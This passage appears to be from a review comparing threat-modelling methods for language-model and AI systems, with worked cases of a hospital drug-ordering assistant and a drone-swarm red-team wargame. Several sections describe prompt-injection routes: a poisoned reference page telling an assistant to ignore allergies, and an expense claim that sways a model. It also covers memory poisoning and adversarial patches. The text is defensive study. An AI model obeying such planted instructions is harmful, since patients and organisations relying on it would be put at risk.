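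Mauri and Damiani then worked out how the data at each stage of development could fail and which threats could cause each failure. Their case study was a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. Devices at the power stations sign the sensor readings. The company labels the readings and sends them to a separate platform for training.

An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false records or changing the labels on real ones. The signatures prevent the first attack but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the devices sign the readings. Following the data from place to place exposes this gap quickly. An analyst who drew only the running system would have missed it, and one who drew the development team as a single box might have missed it too.

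The scoring is less convincing. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10, and scored tampering at 4.4 and spoofing at 4.0. Raising a single spoofing rating by three points would reverse the order. They warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective.

A later framework, also called *STRIDE-AI* (2026), covers generative AI and combines STRIDE with attack trees. It extends STRIDE's tampering category to include contaminating training data, and its elevation of privilege category to include *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The analyst then builds attack trees for the threats and chooses defences by risk score.

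### PHANTOM-B

Shostack (2026), who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, instead leaves STRIDE unchanged. *PHANTOM-B*, published in July, is a separate checklist for the parts of a system that contain a language model, while STRIDE still covers the whole system. The eight letters in PHANTOM-B stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

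Shostack gives the example of a language model that processes expense claims. An employee submits a claim with a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve extravagant expenses than to argue about them. If the only control is the model's judgement, the model may well approve a stay at the Ritz. Shostack considers prompt injection unsolvable at present and concludes that the possible harm depends on what the model can do. An STPA-Sec analyst would reach the same conclusion by listing the model's commands, starting with "approve a claim".

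Two of the letters stand for mistakes that people make about the model, and STRIDE has no category for either. Anthropomorphization means treating the model as a person who might feel guilt, and over-reliance means accepting its output because checking takes effort. In STPA terms, both can give a human controller a wrong process model. Charnetzki had also found over-reliance in a plain STPA of generative AI.

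PHANTOM-B deliberately omits defences and threats that matter only to people who train models. Shostack, who invented it, rates it as easy to learn and use but low in detail, and rates ATLAS as high in detail but hard to learn and use. The paper reports no trial in which teams used the checklist. Its main attraction is that a developer could apply it in an afternoon, whereas STPA-Sec would probably take longer.

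### Attack paths through a hospital assistant

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines three of the methods to assess a representative healthcare assistant, in which an agent passes questions to a language model, patient records and outside services. It takes threats from STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP and arranges them in an attack tree under the goal "intervene in medical procedures". The tree's five main branches are prompt injection, poor separation of sessions, errors in the agent's task handling, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic.

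They then scored four outcomes by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The likelihood depends mainly on the easiest path to the outcome.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Procedures carried out without authorisation | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

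Misdiagnosis ranked first because of its higher impact. Misdiagnosis and corrupted medication advice both have a likelihood of 4, since prompt injection can cause either and requires no medical knowledge or special access. Clinicians and security practitioners had not yet reviewed the ratings.

In a second study, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi replaced the likelihood ratings with numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They matched each step of an attack to a similar published flaw and used that flaw's score for ease of exploitation. The easiest step sets the score when an attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest sets it when the attacker has to complete them all.

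Prompt injection scored 3.89 for ease and 7.5 overall. Defending against all five ways of gaining control of the prompt channel, with measures such as stronger logins and secure connections, lowered the ease score to 1.62, or about 5.3 overall. Safeguarding only the prompts themselves lowered the ease score to 2.22. Doing both left it at 1.62, because the score depends only on the hardest step.

Scoring an attack only by its hardest step understates the benefit of having several defences. Suppose a model obeys one planted instruction in 20, and doctors overlook one bad recommendation in five. If the two are independent, one attempt in 100 succeeds. If doctors overlooked half as many bad recommendations, the success rate would halve, but a score based only on the harder step would stay the same. Using only the hardest step's CVSS score discards the same information, even though CVSS scores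 aren't probabilities.

A more serious problem is the tree's structure, which requires an attacker to gain control of the prompt channel before any injection, for instance by stealing a login or a key. That makes sense for instructions typed into the assistant. But an attacker who plants instructions in an outside knowledge base needs no access to the hospital's accounts, as the GitHub attack showed, so the drop to 1.62 doesn't apply to them. A control structure would make the error easier to notice, because the knowledge base has its own arrow to the model.

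### One poisoned page, four analyses

This example adapts Nagaraja and Bahsi's case. A hospital assistant drafts drug orders for doctors to sign and consults an outside reference site that accepts corrections from readers. Someone submits a correction containing a hidden instruction to ignore penicillin allergies. A doctor then asks for a treatment for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The assistant reads the altered page and drafts an order for penicillin, and the doctor signs it.

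A STRIDE analyst sees that the page crosses a trust boundary on its way to the assistant. The page could come from an impostor (spoofing), someone could alter it (tampering), or its text could acquire the doctor's authority (elevation of privilege). The analyst would likely recommend verifying the site's identity and requiring signed pages. Neither helps here, because the real site accepted the correction and would sign the page. Elevation of privilege is the useful finding, but to reach it the analyst has to recognise that text can gain privileges.

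An attack-tree analyst starts from "a patient receives a harmful drug". One branch requires the attacker to get text onto the site, the assistant to fetch it, the model to follow it and the doctor to sign. Another branch might be stealing a doctor's login. The tree shows that blocking any one of the four steps closes the first branch. The tree leaves out harm from a page that is merely out of date, because no attacker is involved.

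With a catalogue, the analyst can find the entry for indirect prompt injection in minutes, along with known examples and mitigations, but the entry is the same whether the system belongs to a hospital or a travel agency. In Jedrzejewski and colleagues' mapping, ATLAS links prompt injection to initial access, persistence, defence evasion and privilege escalation.

An STPA-Sec analyst starts with the hazard that a patient has an active order for a drug that is dangerous to them. The unsafe control action is that the assistant drafts a penicillin order for a patient who is allergic to it. A planted instruction could cause this, but so could an outdated page or another patient's notes left in the assistant's memory. The pharmacy's software must therefore reject any order that conflicts with the patient's allergy record, whoever drafted or signed it. This constraint covers all three causes.

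| Method | Main output | Typical defence | What the analyst could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Threats to each data flow and store | Verify the site and its pages | The medical consequence |
| Attack tree | Routes to the harmful drug | Block the cheapest step to block | Harm that nobody intended |
| Catalogue | A named technique with examples | Known mitigations for prompt injection | What this assistant can do |
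| STPA-Sec | A dangerous order and its causes | An allergy check outside the model | How the attacker gets in |

The allergy check is the strongest of these defences because it works whatever the page contains. But it relies on the allergy record, so if an attacker can delete the allergy from that record, the software will approve the order. A STRIDE analyst would routinely list tampering with the record, while an STPA-Sec analyst has to think of it when searching for ways to defeat the new constraint.

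An analyst can first use STPA-Sec to find a constraint, then apply STRIDE and a threat catalogue to the data and software on which the constraint depends. SAMD follows a similar order for medical devices, searching vulnerability databases after the manufacturer has defined the hazards. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* also recommends feeding the threats found with STRIDE into STPA-Sec.

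### No ranking of risks

Ghosh rightly criticizes STPA-Sec for having no built-in risk assessment. A team with 50 loss scenarios and money for ten constraints needs a way to choose, and a worst-case method does not provide one.

There is some evidence that considering risk early improves threat analysis. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares two teams of industrial experts, one using STRIDE and the other a variant that directs attention to the largest risks. The STRIDE team recorded 27 threats, but only four were high-priority and about half lacked enough detail. The other team recorded 13, of which eight were high-priority. This shows that a longer list can be worse, although with only one team per method, the difference could reflect the people rather than the method.

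However, the other methods' scores are less useful for ranking attacks than they appear. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's second study, many quite different attack paths scored about 7.5. They explain that most of the attacks are possible over a network and that CVSS has few settings for such attacks. They advise using the scores mainly to compare defences. Scores this similar would give a team little help in deciding which path to block first.

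Likelihood also changes in response to defences, so any ranking of attacks is temporary. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that hardening the prompt interface could make session theft or model poisoning the easiest way to cause a misdiagnosis.

STPA-Sec supplies the severity half of a ranking, because each scenario leads back to a loss. The hospital can put scenarios that end in death ahead of those that end in a delayed appointment, then prefer low-cost constraints that cover several causes, such as the allergy check. Multiplying likelihood by impact can give a worse order. On the healthcare scale, a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, below a moderate harm that scores 9, even though an attacker might set out to cause the catastrophe.

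An analyst choosing between two expensive constraints that guard against the same loss still needs an estimate of the attacker's effort. STPA-Sec does not provide one, so the analyst has to get it from another method.

### Heavy labour

The work multiplies in the third and fourth steps. The analyst checks each control action for four types of unsafe control action. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the analyst then considers each unsafe control action under four subtypes of loss scenario. For an agent with ten control actions, the third step involves 40 possibilities. If 25 are hazardous, the fourth step requires 100 searches for scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the analyst spends 25 hours on these searches before writing any constraints.

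STRIDE also produces many questions, since applying six threats to 20 elements makes 120. But an analyst can answer many of these in a sentence, whereas a loss scenario must explain how the controller came to give the command. The criticism is therefore fair, especially for a small team with a simple product.

An analyst can reduce the work by keeping the control structure abstract at first and adding detail only where a severe loss is possible. Language models can fill in the tables, but, as with the hiking app, analysts may just spend the time reviewing instead of writing. For learned systems, no published comparison seems to have recorded both the cost of the analyses and the incidents that followed, so it is unknown whether the extra hours save money later.

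### Dependence on the analyst

Two STPA-Sec analysts can easily disagree, because they may draw different control structures, and every later step depends on that structure. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have found different hazards in their AI company. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which rely on judgement but can make it open to inspection.

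*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for software that adjusts itself while running. It gives the analyst a reference control structure, set steps for adapting it, and a minimum list of questions about commands and causes. Following the steps led the researchers to go back and check details of their own example. They did not have several analysts repeat the work, so it is uncertain whether the steps would lead different analysts to more similar results.

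Like STPA-Sec, the other methods depend on the expertise of the people using them. The *CyberShip* comparison notes that the threats found with STRIDE depend on the facilitator's experience, and that CORAS relies on experts in the system. An attack tree contains only the routes that its author thinks of. A catalogue reduces this dependence the most, since two people reading the same list will at least consider the same techniques. In a doctoral thesis on security risk assessment, Labunets found that catalogues can affect how well a method works in practice.

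Another check is to have people attack the analysis, as the red team did in Walsh and colleagues' drone-swarm exercise.

### Known attacks and the model in isolation

A catalogue can contain only attacks that somebody has already described. This limit matters a great deal in a young field, where Jedrzejewski and colleagues' 2025 count of six techniques specific to language models is already old. Shimizu and colleagues' list of sensor attacks had the same limit.

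STPA-Sec avoids part of this problem. The allergy check would work even against a method of deceiving the assistant that nobody has invented yet. But the analyst still needs to know about attacks to judge whether a safeguard will hold. Someone who had never heard of prompt injection might have proposed instructing the assistant to respect allergies, and a planted page could override that instruction. Catalogues are a quick way to learn about such attacks.

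Threat catalogues cover some of the system around the model, so the criticism that they look at the model instead of the system is only partly true. OWASP's list includes weak plug-ins, compromised suppliers and *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more power than it needs. ATLAS covers ordinary intrusion as well as attacks on models. Analysts can use these entries to decide what to examine in the surrounding system, but not to determine which powers are excessive, because the catalogues are written without knowledge of the particular agent. Permission to delete files, for example, may be essential for one agent and unnecessary for another.

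### Experiments with several analysts

There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which several analysts used STPA-Sec and a rival method on a machine-learning system. Such an experiment would need separate groups of analysts working from the same system description, and an independent way to judge their results.

The nearest experiments tested other systems or other methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students used STPA and two older methods on train doors, aircraft collision avoidance and antilock brakes. The experiment concerned safety and involved no attacker or trained model. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each element or to each interaction between elements. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of their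 threats that were correct or in how quickly they found them, but this does not establish that the variants were equally good.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (short descriptions of how someone might abuse a system), though in one experiment the difference was not statistically significant. It also notes that none of these studies examined how to help people decide whether a threat is real. That question matters more now that a language model can produce a thousand candidate threats in a few minutes.

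Judging the results is the hardest part of any such experiment. Jedrzejewski and colleagues report that no agreed benchmark exists for the quality of a threat model, and that nobody has validated methods for language-model applications in industry. Counting findings is a poor substitute, as the ship's 17 unsafe control actions and the STRIDE team's 27 threats both show. It would be better to attack the finished systems and record which group's constraints prevented the losses.

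## A wargame test of STPA-Sec on a drone swarm

Defenders tend to stop looking for attacks once they have filled in their tables, and attackers look for what those tables omit. Walsh and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute included both roles in an exercise presented in March 2026. One team used STPA-Sec to defend a drone swarm, and another used a modified version to plan attacks on it. The researchers then counted how many of the attacks the defenders had anticipated.

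### What it would mean for an analysis to be complete

An STPA-Sec analysis is complete if the analysts have found every scenario through which someone could cause an unacceptable loss. A finished table shows that somebody has dealt with every slot, but it can't establish completeness, which depends on the system and on everyone who might attack it.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but an analyst can still miss unsafe control actions within a type. Each type may contain none, one or several. Suppose a guard drone can leave its route to investigate something odd. Under "hazardous when given", an analyst writes that the drone investigates when its battery is too low to get home. Investigating may be dangerous in other situations too, and the analyst could overlook them because the type already has an entry.

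Finding every cause is even harder. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc" compared with the search for unsafe control actions. To address this, Thomas sorts scenarios by whether the problem is in the controller's decision, its feedback, the path that carries the command, or the controlled process. Combining these four categories with the four types of unsafe control action gives 16 templates, and a reviewer can check that none has been skipped. But the analyst still has to question experts or work through a model of the controller to find the specific causes within a template.

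Thomas lists 14 example projects and reports that the new procedure found overlooked critical scenarios in every application. This is weak evidence that the procedure is better, because Thomas developed it. It is stronger evidence that analysts had been missing critical scenarios, because the report comes from one of STPA's own developers.

A team can also produce a full set of STPA documents and still do a poor analysis. Thomas and Young audited a government project on which a talented team had worked for years, producing control structures, unsafe control actions and scenarios. Of the 70 items in the auditors' worksheet, which was based on the SAE standard, 57 scored zero and none got full marks. The standard was still new, which excuses some of the low scores, but the auditors also found that the team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the required work. By contrast, they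 report that the US Air Force, with training and a facilitator, needed only a week or two to apply STPA before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI.

### Why the attackers used the method too

A *red team* plays the attacker and a *blue team* plays the defender. The institute had found that in red teaming of generative AI, testers attack the model instead of the whole system and don't connect their attacks to real harm. Walsh and colleagues wanted to correct both weaknesses.

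Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, summarise the institute's review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. All of the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the system or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, likewise object that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models.

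An AI red team testing a drone swarm might therefore print adversarial patches, while a cybersecurity team tried to break into the radio link. Neither team would necessarily ask what a drone does when it sees something it can't identify.

Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge. Opponents object that AI differs in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whichever field it belongs to.

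### The swarm and the two teams

The drones in the exercise patrol the perimeter of a military base. A single human operator gives instructions to a language-model agent, which issues mission commands through a tool server. A flight control system turns these commands into movements. A vision model checks the sensor data for anything worth reporting, and the operator receives status updates and alerts.

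The defenders worked from the actual design. The attackers had incomplete knowledge of it, so they changed the steps.

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | List the losses and hazards to prevent | Choose the losses and hazards to bring about |
| Control structure | Draw the system as designed | Work out what any such system must do |
| Unsafe control actions | Find commands that could lead to a hazard | Do the same without knowing the design |
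| Scenarios | Find possible attacks, and prefer defences that work against several | Find attacks that would work on several designs, and plan reconnaissance to fill gaps in knowledge |

The attackers developed the control structure using a method for designing safe systems. *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) demonstrates the method on air traffic management for flights within cities. In one loss scenario, the traffic system identifies a coming collision but is busy handling others. The designer turns this into a requirement to resolve every conflict the system identifies, and then into a responsibility, "prevent conflicts". That responsibility requires commands, such as changes to flight paths, and feedback, such as current aircraft positions. The designer decides only later whether a control centre or each aircraft will carry it out.

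The attackers applied the same reasoning to a system they couldn't see. They concluded that it must plan the mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember anything reportable. The defenders' design included all five responsibilities. This is a useful result from so little information, although anyone familiar with drones could probably have guessed most of the list. Walsh and colleagues do not report whether the attackers missed any other responsibilities in the design.

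### The same losses, but one missing hazard

Both teams listed the same four losses in different orders. The defenders put death or injury first, followed by equipment, the mission and sensitive information. The attackers put information first, then the mission, death or injury, and equipment. If the order reflects priorities, defenders who spent their budget from the top of their own list would protect sensitive information last, even though these attackers wanted it most.

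Most of the hazards also matched.

| Defenders' hazards | Attackers' hazards |
|---|---|
| A drone comes too close to other objects in flight | A drone is too close to other aircraft |
| A drone comes too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or to objects |
| The system reports hostile activity that isn't there; the system misses hostile activity | A drone can't collect and report mission data accurately |
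| The system sends information over an insecure channel; the system releases information to someone unauthorised | A drone can't protect mission data |
| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious actor gets physical access to a drone |
| None | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues find the agreement unsurprising, because hazards don't depend on how engineers build the system. By the same reasoning, the defenders could have found the last hazard without more technical detail. Bakirtzis and colleagues' earlier drone analysis had included loss of control.

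The omission may have had a limited effect, since an uncontrollable drone is also likely to hit something or fall into enemy hands, and the defenders had listed both. The *Handbook* also recommends that analysts check for a missing hazard when they find an unsafe control action that fits none of the listed ones. But this works only if they think of that unsafe control action without the hazard to prompt them.

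### Three ways to prevent an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in some detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

In the disguise attack, intruders dress as friendly forces. The drones guard a friendly base, so they must not raise an alert about every soldier they see. The attack failed because the defenders had planned to identify friendly forces with AprilTags, which are printed markers that a camera can read. This result assumes the intruders have no tag. Anyone who can photograph a tag can copy it, so the base would have to change the tags often or check them in some other way.

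In the patch attack, intruders wear a printed pattern designed to make the vision model miss them. The defenders considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken their effect. Nobody could tell from discussion alone whether these measures would be enough, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that practical red teaming was needed to find out.

The decoy attack exploits a rule that makes drones leave their planned routes to investigate ambiguous signals. The attackers create such a signal away from the real intrusion, and a drone goes to investigate it. The defenders had no mitigation for this attack, and it succeeded.

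In the decoy attack, the signal really is ambiguous, and the drone follows a sensible rule for dealing with it. In the terms used earlier for cars, the estimate is true and the policy works as its designers intended. Making the vision model resistant to patches would therefore not help, and a human sentry could fall for the same trick. Testers who examined only the model would have had no reason to look for this attack.

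The decoy attack also shows that an analyst can cover all of Thomas's classes and still miss something. The table sorts five of the attackers' ideas by class, which Walsh and colleagues did not do.

| Where the trouble lies | Why no useful alert results | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's decision | The person is in view, but the system treats them as friendly or doesn't recognise them | Disguise; adversarial patch |
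| Its feedback | The person is out of view because the drone is elsewhere | Decoy signals |
| The path to the operator | The drone sends an alert that doesn't arrive | Radio jamming |
| The operator's response | The alert arrives among too many others | A flood of alerts from several drones |

A defender who had written "fog hides the intruder" in the second row would have covered that class without thinking of decoys.

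To stop the decoy attack, the defenders could require that no stretch of the perimeter go unwatched for more than a minute while a drone investigates. Another drone could cover the gap. But the attackers' list also includes making two drones investigate at once. With enough decoys, the system must either leave a signal unexamined or leave a gap in the perimeter. The designers should decide in advance which it will do and make sure the operator knows when it does so.

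### Half the attacks were a surprise

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the defenders' design. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52 per cent). Of all 21 attacks, three succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

The team had only one irrelevant idea, which is impressive given that it hadn't seen the design. But relevance, like SAMD's precision on medical devices, only measures the share of findings that are useful, so it can't show how many useful ones are missing.

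The published counts don't show whether anticipating an attack helped the defenders stop it. All ten attacks that at least partly succeeded could be among the 11 surprises, which would mean the defenders stopped every attack they anticipated. Or the defenders could have anticipated most of the ten and failed to stop them. These possibilities would lead to very different judgements of STPA-Sec. A table of four numbers, giving how many anticipated attacks and how many surprises were stopped or at least partly succeeded, would show which is correct.

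The overlap between two teams can also give a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

*total ≈ (defenders' attacks × attackers' attacks) / attacks on both lists*

If the defenders had listed 30 attacks (a number invented for this example), the estimated total would be 30 × 21 / 10 = 63. The two lists together would contain 41 different attacks, leaving an estimated 22 that neither team listed. The formula assumes that the teams searched independently. Two teams using versions of the same method would probably think of many of the same attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

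### How much one exercise can show

The exercise was done on paper and covered only one design. The participants judged the outcomes, and another group might have judged some attacks differently. The counts have no category for undecided attacks, so the patch attack must have been counted as a success, partial success or failure, although nobody could settle its outcome. The published list contains 20 attacks, not 21. The missing one may be the attack judged irrelevant, but Walsh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

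There appears to be no written report and no follow-up with real drones or models.

The test's main limitation is that it had no comparison group. Defenders using STRIDE or a threat catalogue might have anticipated five of the attacks, or 15. Ghosh's comparison on an object classifier did include a second method.

Walsh and colleagues draw five conclusions, and the exercise supports some much better than others. It best supports the conclusion that wargames help identify which mitigations need further testing, because the patch attack is a direct example. It also provides fairly good evidence that a red team can infer a system's responsibilities without seeing the design, at least for a familiar kind of system.

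They also conclude that STPA-Sec gets red teams to consider the whole system. Judging by their titles, only about five of the 20 listed attacks target a trained model, including a prompt injection placed in the drones' surroundings and false alarms that poison the agent's memory. The rest include draining a battery, stringing wires too thin for a drone to detect, and waiting until conditions degrade the sensors. This approach is very different from that of the AI red teams in the institute's review. But people asked to attack a drone swarm might well think of batteries and wires without STPA-Sec.

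The paper also concludes that system theory directs red teams towards the most valuable losses. This largely follows from the instructions, which had the attackers begin by choosing losses. Nobody measured whether their attacks would do more harm than another red team's.

The remaining conclusion, that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop mitigations, is hard to reconcile with the defenders' failure to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks (52 per cent). It is true of the other ten, but defenders who treated their finished analysis as complete would have been unprepared for the 11 they missed, even though they knew the design and the attackers did not.

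But the attackers found those 11 with a version of the same method, so the gap doesn't show that STPA-Sec can't find them. The attackers had a different aim and a different control structure, either of which could explain what they added. Before approving an analysis, an organisation could therefore have a second team repeat it from the attacker's side, add what that team finds, and bring in new attackers until they find little that the analysis missed. Walsh and colleagues reported only one round, so it isn't known how many rounds this would take.
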